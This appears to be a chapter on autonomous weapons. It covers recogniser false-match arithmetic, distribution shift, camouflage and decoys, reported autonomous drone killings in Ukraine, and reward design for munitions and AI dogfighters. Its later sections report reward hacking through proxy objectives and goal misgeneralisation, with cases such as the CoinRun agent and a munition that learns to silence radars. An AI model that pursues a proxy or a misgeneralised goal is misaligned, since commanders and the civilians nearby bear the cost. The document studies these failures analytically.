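Engineers normally choose the threshold θ by trying several values on labelled pictures kept out of training, counting the mistakes at each and settling on a compromise. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that finds targets in radar images, describes the two standard measures. The probability of detection is the share of real targets that the system finds, and the probability of false alarm is the share of harmless objects that it wrongly matches. Some radar detectors keep the false-alarm rate constant by raising the threshold where the background is noisier. This works well against random clutter but does little to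 stop the system from mistaking a similar-looking bus for a missile launcher.

A score of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance that the object is a target only when the mix of objects is like the one in the training set. Suppose half of the training pictures showed armoured vehicles, the targets, and a score of 0.95 did mean odds of 19 to 1 for that mix. The weapon then flies over a district with five armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. Civilian vehicles are now 200 times as common as targets, so the odds fall to 19 to 200. The same score now means a chance of about 9%, even though the vehicles look no different from those in the training set. Engineers can correct the scores for the new mix, but only if somebody knows roughly what it is.

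### Five targets among a thousand civilian vehicles

The same district shows how many strikes would go wrong. The Patriot calculation assumed that the system caught every missile, whereas a recogniser also misses some of its targets. Suppose there are m real targets, which the system detects at a rate d, and n civilian vehicles, which it falsely matches at a rate f. On average it makes md correct engagements and nf wrong ones, so

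*share of engagements that are wrong = nf / (md + nf)*.

In an area with five targets and 1,000 civilian vehicles, a weapon that detects 90% of the targets and falsely matches 0.1% of the civilian vehicles makes an average of 4.5 correct engagements and 1 wrong one, so about 18% of its engagements are wrong. If conditions change and the false-match rate rises to 1%, it makes 10 wrong engagements, and about 69% of the total are wrong. The table shows three more cases.

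| Situation | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 4.5 | 1 | 18% |
| False-match rate rises to 1% | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |
| Camouflage halves the detection rate to 45% | 2.25 | 1 | 31% |
| Enemy adds 10 decoys, which match at 90% | 4.5 | 10 (9 decoys, 1 civilian vehicle) | 69% |
| False-match rate of 1%, but only 10 civilian vehicles in the area | 4.5 | 0.1 | 2% |

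These rates are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any real weapon. The calculation assumes that the system assesses every vehicle exactly once, that it has enough munitions to attack everything that matches, and that no human checks the matches. It also gives all civilian vehicles the same false-match rate, although real mistakes may cluster. For example, one district might have dozens of wrong strikes because the local farmers all drive a model of lorry that the system mistakes for a target, while another district has none.

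Assuming a single look understates the risk of wrong strikes, because a circling drone sees the same car many times. If it assesses every vehicle ten times, attacks after any one match and makes independent errors, the chance of falsely matching a given car is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. About two-thirds of the strikes would then be wrong even in familiar conditions. The real effect would be smaller, because successive views of one car tend to produce the same mistake. Designers can also require several matches in a row, but the weapon would then miss more real targets.

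Accuracy, the share of all objects that a system classifies correctly, can hide a large rise in wrong strikes. The radar survey lists it among the most commonly used performance measures of recent years. Accuracy is 99.9% in the first row of the table and 99.0% in the second. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would see a drop of less than one percentage point, while the share of strikes that were wrong rose from under a fifth to over two-thirds.

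The last row matters most to a commander, because the commander chooses the area. Confining the weapon to a place with ten civilian vehicles more than makes up for a recogniser that has become ten times worse. This also bears on an argument Kramer reports from some experts, that future weapons should be required to have AI because an ordinary shell falls without any check on what it will hit. The argument is strong if the recogniser can only cancel a strike on a point that a person has already chosen, since its false matches then only fail to stop an attack that would have happened anyway. It is much weaker if the recogniser searches a district for targets, because every harmless object there is another chance of a mistake.

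### Distribution shift, camouflage and decoys

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. If engineers measure a false-match rate of 0.1% on one set of pictures, that rate may not hold for pictures taken in other conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how to test AI systems in use, argues that the conditions of a test are part of any claim based on it. It cites automated driving, where developers test a car for particular places, weather, roads and traffic, and need further evidence to make claims about other conditions. A comparable claim for a weapon might be "0.1% in summer daylight, over paved roads, from 300 metres", but an army at war can't count on staying within those limits.

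A shift can affect either kind of error. Snow on a tank's hull may hide the features the network relies on, so the detection rate falls. In a new region, civilian lorries may look more like army ones, so the false-match rate rises. In both cases, the threshold stays where engineers set it for the old conditions.

An enemy can deliberately cause either error. Camouflage lowers the detection rate, so fewer strikes are correct and the share of wrong strikes rises even when no more civilians die. Decoys add objects that match the target category. A decoy only has to score above the threshold and need not fool a person who looks carefully. In the table, ten decoys produce the same share of wrong strikes as a tenfold rise in the false-match rate. However, nine of the ten wrong strikes hit dummies and waste munitions, while all ten hit civilian vehicles when the false-match rate rises.

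*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) includes a test on real pictures of military vehicles. The dataset covers 15 types of vehicle, with 24 training images and 10 validation images of each, and 432 test images in all. Only seven types, including the American M1A2, the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, had images under camouflage. The camouflage was foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Most of these images were close-up photographs from the ground, and the vehicles were generally still clearly visible. The difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart when the camouflage covered their distinguishing details.

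That distinction can separate friend from enemy. A recogniser that confuses a Leopard 2 with a T-90 has correctly detected a tank, but the tank may belong to its own side. In Ukraine, even a recogniser that identified every tank type correctly could not reliably tell which side a tank was on, because both armies have captured and reused each other's tanks.

The dataset has only 69 images of multi-spectral camouflage, so a single image changes the result by more than one percentage point. Even if a recogniser got all 69 right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 4%, because the upper 95% limit on the error rate after N independent trials with no errors is about 3/N. A dataset made up entirely of military vehicles also can't be used to measure how often a recogniser falsely matches civilian vehicles. To show that this false-match rate was below 0.1%, engineers would need,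 by the same formula, to test about 3,000 civilian vehicles without one false match, and to repeat the test for snow, for dusk and for each new region.

Research on landmine detection compares familiar and unfamiliar conditions more directly. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested several families of detectors on images of two types of surface mine, first under conditions like those in training and then under different ones. The detectors ranked differently in the two tests, so the best detector under familiar conditions was not a safe choice for a new place. Larger networks did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones of the same family. Mines are small and don't move, so the results may not apply to vehicles, but they are evidence against relying on a larger network to solve the problem.

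Researchers often simulate changed conditions because they cannot produce weather such as snowstorms on demand. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, built six simulated sets of aerial images, each with different weather, and trained a detector on each. They then tested the detectors on mixtures of weather that differed significantly from the training data. This design lets researchers change only the weather in a scene. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, started with drone images of military scenes. The image set lacked many real-world conditions, so they made grey-scale, thermal, night-vision and obscured versions.

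However, simulation causes a shift of its own. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target and tested them on measured images of the same ten. The simulated images were careful copies, but their backgrounds were more benign than the real ones. Another test set showed targets from a higher angle, which shortened their radar shadows and so may have changed their signatures. The study also included 7,200 images of random noise, which are a useful check because a classifier that has to choose among ten targets will assign even noise to one of them unless it has some way to reject an image.

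Camouflage designed to defeat a detector may keep working when the scene changes more reliably than the detector does. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers pasted two camouflaged vehicles for each type of scene into five new backgrounds, with changes that included rain, fog, summer and winter. The camouflage still misled the detectors. All the new backgrounds were the same type of scene as the original, so the test doesn't show that a pattern made for one type of scene would work in another.

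A weapon could in principle detect that conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested three open-source tools on drone and other remote-sensing images, measuring how well they detected shifts and how long they took. The tools differed in both, with a trade-off between detection and response time. A slow warning is of little use on a small munition with a cheap computer and a few seconds left before impact. Even a fast warning helps only if somebody has already decided how the weapon should respond.

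### The radar example with a learned category

Suppose staff give the munition over the air corridor a camera and have it target the learned category "air-defence equipment" instead of the radar's pulse pattern. The radar looks the same after the ceasefire and after the capture, so the munition attacks in both cases, as it did under the fixed rule. It also attacks when the radar is beside the hospital, unless its designers have trained it to recognise medical markings and hold fire near them, and the markings are visible from the air.

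The learned category may do better only with the passive sensor. If the new sensor resembles equipment in the training pictures, the munition could attack it without anyone having listed that model, which a library of pulses could never do. But the match would depend on the sensor's appearance, not on its role in watching the corridor. A mobile-phone mast with similar antennas might score just as highly, and so would the silent radar.

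### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, disclosed a test that may have been the first time autonomous drones killed soldiers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which draws on his interview with New Scientist, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024, using what his company called "Terminator Mode". The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

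Humans chose the area, launch time and mode, while the drones' software classified objects as targets and selected which to attack. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about the interview, says the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, and Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed". If that is literally true, the recogniser only had to distinguish people and vehicles from the ground, and the choice of area had to ensure that they were enemies. The United States made the same argument about a headquarters complex in its 2018 paper. But a front line also contains wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender, and a category such as "person" includes them even though the law of war protects them.

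No stage is known to have failed, but nobody was watching the attack. The deaths were inferred from what the later drones filmed, and something else on a busy front could have killed the soldiers. It is unclear which categories the makers had taught the software, whether several drones attacked the same target, and what the rest of the ten drones hit. Even a complete list of the dead would not give a false-match rate, because that also requires knowing how many protected people and objects came into the drones' view and were not attacked.

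The account comes from a drone maker with an interest in his drones' reputation, and the German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented it as the manufacturer's claim. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the company has not repeated the trial. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic took the attack as a sign that keeping humans involved is militarily more effective, but one trial is weak evidence for that. Ukraine's ban on drones making the final choice to attack a human could equally explain why there was no second test, although officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

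### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians.

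According to the Ukrainian officials and experts whom Kramer interviewed, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. They had loaded it with pictures of the terrain so that it could follow landmarks, and its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, among other things. Near the station, it was to find its exact target by itself. Humans had therefore fixed the place and the category of target, and the software selected which object to attack and how to reach it. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Training in virtual reality would also make the drone vulnerable to differences between simulated and real backgrounds.

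*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the drone "fully autonomous", which fits the last part of the flight better than the whole mission. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece that calls for a treaty, says the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but it omits that they also selected a petrol station in a city, where they could expect to find people.

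The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. No report describes the software mistaking a person or a wall for a propane tank, so better target recognition would probably not have saved the three victims. If the drone had cleared the building and worked as planned, it would have struck a tank of flammable gas at a petrol station and might have killed more people. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks in these trials, as well as at military recruitment centres, for reasons that are not clear. On that account, people had chosen a civilian target before the software played any part.

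The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes mainly from the wreckage of this drone and others like it. The lack of antennas shows that nobody was flying it by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a pilot either. Bondar called the Nvidia computer module found on board "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered modules were its Jetson Orin, a product for robotics and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars. The module shows that the drone could have run a recogniser, but doesn't prove that it ran one.

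The stored data are better evidence. They were unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they found code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack. But that analysis comes from one side in the war. Kramer writes that propane tanks were "most likely" the target, and nobody has established whether the software had picked one out before the drone hit the wall.

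## Goals and rewards in place of listed actions

A weapon with a learned category may choose its own target, but people have already decided that it will attack. When people give a machine a goal instead, they let it choose the action too. Suppose the munition over the air corridor carries a jammer as well as a warhead, and staff give it the goal of keeping the enemy from watching the corridor for an hour. Its software then has to work out whether to strike, jam or do something else. Engineers build such systems mainly with planning or reinforcement learning, and both methods require somebody to turn the goal into numbers first.

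### Planning and reinforcement learning

A planning program uses a model of its surroundings to predict the result of each action. It tries out many sequences of actions in the model, scores the predicted outcomes against the goal and carries out the first step of the best sequence. Then it takes new sensor readings and plans again. Nobody has to list the right actions in advance, but the planner can't account for anything its model leaves out.

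Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and reward. The program in training, called an agent, follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. At first it acts more or less at random, usually in a simulator. After each action, a reward function written by the designers returns a number, and the training program adjusts the policy so that actions leading to high totals become more likely. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning for wargames, names credit assignment as one of the difficulties. This is the problem of determining which of many earlier actions led to a reward that arrives late. Reinforcement learning is attractive because an agent may find solutions that no human expert anticipated.

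The two methods differ in how easily a commander can change the goal. A planner uses an explicit goal during the mission, so staff can change a number in it an hour before launch and get different behaviour. A trained policy usually doesn't contain the reward function that designers used to train it. A commander who disagrees with the reward would normally need engineers to train a new policy, unless they had built the old one to accept commands as an input.

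Military researchers have tried using reinforcement learning to direct whole forces as well as single machines. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, 2021) describes how the U.S. Army's research laboratory adapted a popular game and a realistic military simulation to train an "artificial commander" to direct a blue force against a red one. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) discusses a future assistant that would suggest courses of action to staff who have time to consider only a few. It would learn by maximising a predefined reward over millions of simulated games, so whoever wrote the reward would have decided what counts as winning before the commander received a mission.

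### Where the commander's intent enters

The task of such a system can be written as:

*Choose π to maximise* E[R(π)] *subject to* E[H(π)] ≤ C.

Here π is the policy or plan, R is the total reward from the mission, and H is the harm the mission does, for example the number of civilian casualties. E is the average over the mission's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and C is the cap on expected harm. The reward is often a weighted sum, R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, in which each f measures a quantity such as the minutes the corridor went unwatched or the number of munitions spent.

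The commander's purpose has to enter through the measured quantities f. The weights w determine how much of one thing the system will give up for another, and the cap C sets a limit that the system may not exceed, however much success doing so would bring. Written orders state the purpose, and the rules of engagement state many of the limits, but they rarely give the weights. An order to take a hill, for example, doesn't specify how many soldiers the company may lose. An officer can use judgement to decide, but a maximising program must be given a number. If the designers leave casualties out of both the reward and the constraint, they have given casualties a weight of zero.

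Designers can also reward a mission in stages. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines "reward machines", which are diagrams of states joined by transitions. Each transition specifies what the agent has to observe and how much reward it then gets. For the munition, designers could reward a strike only after the agent had checked for a hospital. The researchers ran experiments that included noisy and uncertain observations, and concluded that current methods needed to be made more robust before they were ready for critical missions. Because of noise, an agent could wrongly register "no hospital", move to the next state and collect the reward for striking.

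### Striking or jamming beside the hospital

In the first change to the radar example, the radar moves beside a hospital. Suppose that a strike would succeed with probability 0.9 and cause 0.3 civilian casualties on average, while jamming would succeed with probability 0.6 and hurt nobody. Success is worth 10 points and each casualty costs w points. The scores are then

*strike: 0.9 × 10 − 0.3w = 9 − 0.3w*

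*jam: 0.6 × 10 = 6*

| Cost of one casualty, in points | Strike | Jam | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | Strike |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6 | Strike |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 15 | 4.5 | 6 | Jam |

The choice flips at w = 10, where a casualty costs exactly as much as success is worth. The commander may never have stated a figure on either side of that line. In general, if success is worth V, the two actions succeed with probabilities p(strike) and p(jam), and the strike causes h expected casualties, the flip comes at

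*w = V × (p(strike) − p(jam)) / h*.

The estimates therefore matter as much as the penalty. If the strike would really cause 0.6 casualties, the decision flips at a penalty of 5 points. If the hospital opened yesterday and the munition has no record of it, h may be close to zero in its model, and the munition will strike at almost any penalty.

A planner may also find a better plan than either of these, without anyone having listed it. Suppose the munition can tell whether jamming has worked and still has time to strike if it hasn't. If a failed attempt to jam doesn't affect the strike, jamming first and striking only after a failure succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 and causes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 expected casualties. At a penalty of 15 points per casualty, this plan scores 9.6 − 1.8 = 7.8, which beats both of the simple actions. Whether to strike after jamming fails still depends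 on the penalty, but the decision now changes at 30 points per casualty, because the strike is the only way left to earn the expected 9 points.

A cap on expected harm sets no explicit exchange rate between casualties and mission success, but it can create one implicitly. Suppose the choice is again between striking and jamming, and the cap is 0.1 expected casualties per mission. If the cap applies to the average over many missions, the software can meet it by striking at random in one mission out of three. That raises the average score for success from 6 to 7 points and adds 0.1 expected casualties per mission, which is again 10 points per casualty. Few commanders would accept leaving a strike near a hospital to chance. Designers can rule this out by applying the cap to each decision separately, and any cap below 0.3 then forbids the strike.

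An explicit weight has an advantage because lawyers can question it before launch. A commander who orders the strike also trades expected deaths against the mission, but usually without stating the rate. However, a fixed weight is a poor substitute for the legal test of excessive harm, because the military advantage varies. It is much larger if forty aircraft are about to fly through the corridor than if one is, so the value of success would have to change with the operation. The formula also gives the same score to a 30% chance of one death and a 1% chance of thirty, because the expected number of deaths is 0.3 in both cases.

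### The passive sensor and the other changes

When a passive sensor took over from the radar, the munition with fixed settings circled over the silent radar and reported nothing. A goal-driven munition can do better. Suppose it earns 10 points if the friendly aircraft cross unseen, and the new sensor, according to its model, would detect them with probability 0.8. Doing nothing has an expected score of 2 points, and so does destroying the radar, because the sensor would still work. If a warning would let the aircraft take another route with a 0.7 chance of crossing unseen, sending it has an expected score of 7. The planner therefore sends the warning, although nobody wrote a rule to warn aircraft when a radar goes silent.

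The munition first has to discover the sensor, which is difficult because a passive sensor transmits nothing. It might have to infer from enemy fighters turning towards the aircraft that the enemy is still watching. A trained policy would also need to have been trained on something similar in simulation, or to generalise well from its training. The highest-scoring action might be to strike the new sensor, a kind of object that the order never mentioned. The reward doesn't show whether the commander would permit that, so designers would have to specify this in the constraints.

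A goal helps less with the ceasefire and the capture, because the model predicts the same benefit from a strike as before unless the munition receives news of the change.

### Proxy objectives and the AlphaDogfight trials

The munition found the useful action because its reward was based on the aircraft in the corridor. Designers might easily have rewarded it for making the radar stop transmitting, which is simpler to measure. That would have been a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the commander wants. When the enemy switched the radar off, the munition would have received its full reward while the new sensor tracked every aircraft.

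Dogfighting software gives a documented example of how closely behaviour can follow the details of a reward. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against one another. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the scoring. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

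*(3000 − d) / 2500*,

or 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. The formula has no term for the risk of collision or for flying through the debris of the aircraft just destroyed.

The winning agent, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, immediately turned towards its opponent and flew straight at it while firing. It veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Human pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The distance prevents accidents and also reflects a danger in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may suck metal into the engine. Heron's agent scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost 16 times. It then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot, who never fired a shot.

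The link between reward and tactics is easiest to trace in the runner-up, because Lockheed Martin published its reward functions. The company trained three policies, and a fourth program chose among them ten times a second. The first policy was meant to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its reward for position was about +1 point when the aircraft pointed at its opponent from directly behind and about −1 when it did so from directly in front. For the other two policies, known as shooters, the reward for position depended only on where the nose pointed, so both positions scored 0, the highest possible value. The shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. They lost points for flying too low and for letting the opponent line up its gun, but not for coming too close.

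The designers meant the shooters to be aggressive, and the tactics worked. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. Whether a head-on attack counts as a fault depends on what the Air Force would use the aircraft for. With a pilot aboard, the commander certainly cares about collisions and debris, but the reward has no terms for them. A commander might accept the same risk with a cheap uncrewed aircraft. The two cases would need different rewards, even though the contest scored them alike.

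Rewarding only the result that will be judged doesn't always work, because an untrained agent may fly for a long time without lining up its gun and so get no reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added intermediate rewards based on fighter pilots' advice, which is known as reward shaping. One version of their switching program learned from the gun-related reward terms alone, and over 300 test fights its wins exceeded its losses by 91. The version they entered in the final was also penalized for pointing away from the opponent and for flying too low, and its margin was 134. The two versions also had different amounts of training, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But the result suggests why engineers keep using proxies they know are imperfect.

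The same difficulty appears in the newest work on making agents follow commands. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) converts commands into small rewards. An agent told to build a certain type of unit earns 0.04 points for each tick of the game clock it spends producing that type, and loses 0.04 for producing a military type nobody requested. Before it can produce any units, it earns points for progress towards a barracks. If a new command replaces an unfinished one after at least 30 ticks, the agent gets up to 30% of the reward for success, depending on its progress. The designers also withhold repeated rewards for the same command within 120 ticks, which makes it harder to collect one reward over and over.

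The researchers do not assume that these rewards preserve the best policy, either for winning the game or for fulfilling the command. This acknowledges the risk but does not show how often it leads to bad behaviour. The best-known military example of a proxy gone wrong is a 2023 story that a simulated drone attacked its operator. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* explains that this was a hypothetical thought experiment the U.S. Air Force never ran, so it is not evidence.

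### Goals that generalise wrongly

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose designers reward the munition only when friendly aircraft cross the corridor undetected, but the simulated enemy always uses radar. Silencing the radar then earns the full reward every time, so the agent may learn to silence radars rather than to keep aircraft undetected. If it does, nobody will notice until an enemy uses a passive sensor.

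*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used simple video games to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. The games came from Procgen, a set that generates new levels automatically so that agents learn skills that carry over. In one of them, CoinRun, an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the far end of the level. When the coin lay elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. More varied training levels reduced the problem, because the agent then had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

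*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with a loss of competence in new conditions. A munition that loses competence, for example by getting lost in a snowstorm, will probably do little. One that has learned the wrong goal may fly perfectly and hunt down a silent radar behind a school. A better model of the world helps the first munition, but can make the second more dangerous by helping it pursue the wrong goal.

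A wrongly learned goal can produce the same behavior as a proxy objective, since in both cases the munition destroys a radar that no longer matters. Engineers can tell them apart by scoring the recorded flight with the reward function. If the score is high, the reward is wrong and they need to rewrite it. If the score is low, the reward was sound but the agent learned something else from it, so they need to change the training.

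*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives and explains why the usual one can miss the problem. The usual objective maximises the average reward over all training environments. Suppose the enemy uses only radar in 990 of 1,000 simulated missions and switches to a passive sensor in the other 10. An agent that protects the corridor earns 10 points in every mission. An agent that only silences radars earns 10 points in the 990 radar missions and nothing in the rest, averaging 9.9. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 1% of the best average, it could settle on either agent.

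The alternative objective uses regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent earns in an environment and the most any agent could earn there. Minimax regret training tries to make the largest regret as small as possible. The radar-silencing agent has a regret of 10 in the passive-sensor missions, however rare they are, while the corridor-protecting agent has none. The researchers proved that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret.

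In small grid-world tests, standard training on randomly varied environments still produced agents with the wrong goal. Existing methods that steer training towards environments with high regret were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for. A battlefield simulator is far more complicated than a grid world. It must also be able to generate passive sensors, so somebody still has to think of them, though no longer of the right response to them.

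### From the X-62A to combat drones

DARPA's program manager called the setting of the 2020 trials a "limited environment" in *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (DARPA, 2020). An Air Force weapons school graduate told Aviation Today (2020) that Heron's agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. Lockheed's team found that identical software produced outputs that differed by around one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. These differences grew over thousands of control steps and sometimes turned a win into a loss, so the team cut off the later decimal places.

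In December 2022, AI agents flew a real fighter for the first time, a specially modified F-16 called the X-62A. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the move from simulated dogfights to real flight took less than three years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the agents had learned on their own in "billions" of simulations that covered a range of conditions and rules of engagement. The aircraft had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles per hour.

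Because people were aboard both aircraft, the test team had to include the training rules that the 2020 contest had left out. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team developed new methods to train agents to follow safety requirements, including collision avoidance, combat training rules and clear avenues of fire, and to test whether they did. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports DARPA's statement that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights and that the agents broke none of the training rules. This is good evidence that designers can make a learned dogfighter respect written limits, at least in a controlled test. The Pentagon classified the results of the dogfights, so outsiders can't judge how much the limits reduced performance.

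By 2026 the Air Force was testing agents on real sensor data. In eight X-62 flights that April, AI agents used an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel programme tested safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft from violating limits set by its users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). These rules resemble the constraint in the formula, except that software can enforce them during the flight, whatever the agent learned in training.

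In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Mock dogfights within visual range are now routine for AI, and combat beyond visual range is the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In a dogfight, both sides can see each other and a simulator can score every second. Rewards are harder to write for long-range combat, where an agent has to act on uncertain information about who and where the enemy is. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in such conditions and how far people can trust it.

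The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it ordered the first production aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril and chose six companies to supply mission autonomy software. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in the autumn the aircraft flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range, using Shield AI's Hivemind software. The demonstration doesn't show how much of this behaviour came from rewards, because engineers can also write tactics by hand.

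Both companies' aircraft have fired missiles, Anduril's in July and General Atomics' in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the targets were digital, in empty airspace over the Mojave Desert, but does not say who authorised the shots. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that four of the drones flew to Florida in early December for their first large exercise, and that the Air Force aims to have at least 500 by 2032.

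In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, gave an example of what the exercise would check: "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?" If pilots choose each target with that button, they can weigh the likely casualties themselves, and the drone's objective need only cover how to carry out the attack.

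## Orders in plain language and systems that copy a commander's judgement

Commanders rarely express their purpose as a reward function. They write or speak it, and someone else has to convert the words into numbers before a planner or a training program can use them. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could remove that step. They learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it, and further training teaches them to follow instructions. A commander could tell such a system to keep the enemy from watching the air corridor for an hour, and explain why. Grant wrote to Sherman in much the same way, but Sherman also knew a great deal that the letter left out.

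### What a subordinate adds to an order

Suppose a lieutenant ordered to deal with the enemy radar finds it next to a hospital, which the order doesn't mention. She has learned the law of war in lessons and the army's usual methods from its doctrine, and has practised similar attacks on exercises. She has also watched her commander make decisions for a year, and may remember him calling off a strike because of a school. From all this, she can judge fairly well what he would want.

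A machine can have some of this. Law and doctrine are the easiest part because they exist as text, so developers can train a language model on the manuals or include the relevant pages with the order. Simulated missions can replace some of the exercises, but exercises also teach the commander what to expect from the lieutenant, and afterwards each can ask what the other was thinking. Knowledge of a particular superior is harder to supply. A model would need a record of that person's decisions, and few commanders are likely to leave one that covers hospitals, schools and ceasefires.

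*Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) assesses which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) revises Bunker's ratings. It takes the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt but bases the concept on mission command instead of advance directives.

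| Principle | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Intent, orders and initiative | Yes and no | Yes, though initiative only within set bounds |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

A "yes and no" means the answer depends on the task. An order to drive to a grid reference leaves little to interpret, while an order to secure a town implies dozens of unstated actions and limits. Risk acceptance gets a plain "yes" because software can put numbers on risks and act on them. Mutual trust gets a "no" in both columns because the machine has no confidence in the commander, even if the commander becomes confident in the machine.

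Bunker also thought that machines lacked motives that armies rely on. The Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA), which published his paper, quotes him as writing that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". These motives matter less for interpreting an order than for carrying it out when that is frightening or requires sacrifice, and a machine without fear may do better there. But fear and shame also restrain soldiers, since a lieutenant who hits a hospital has to live with it and may face a court martial.

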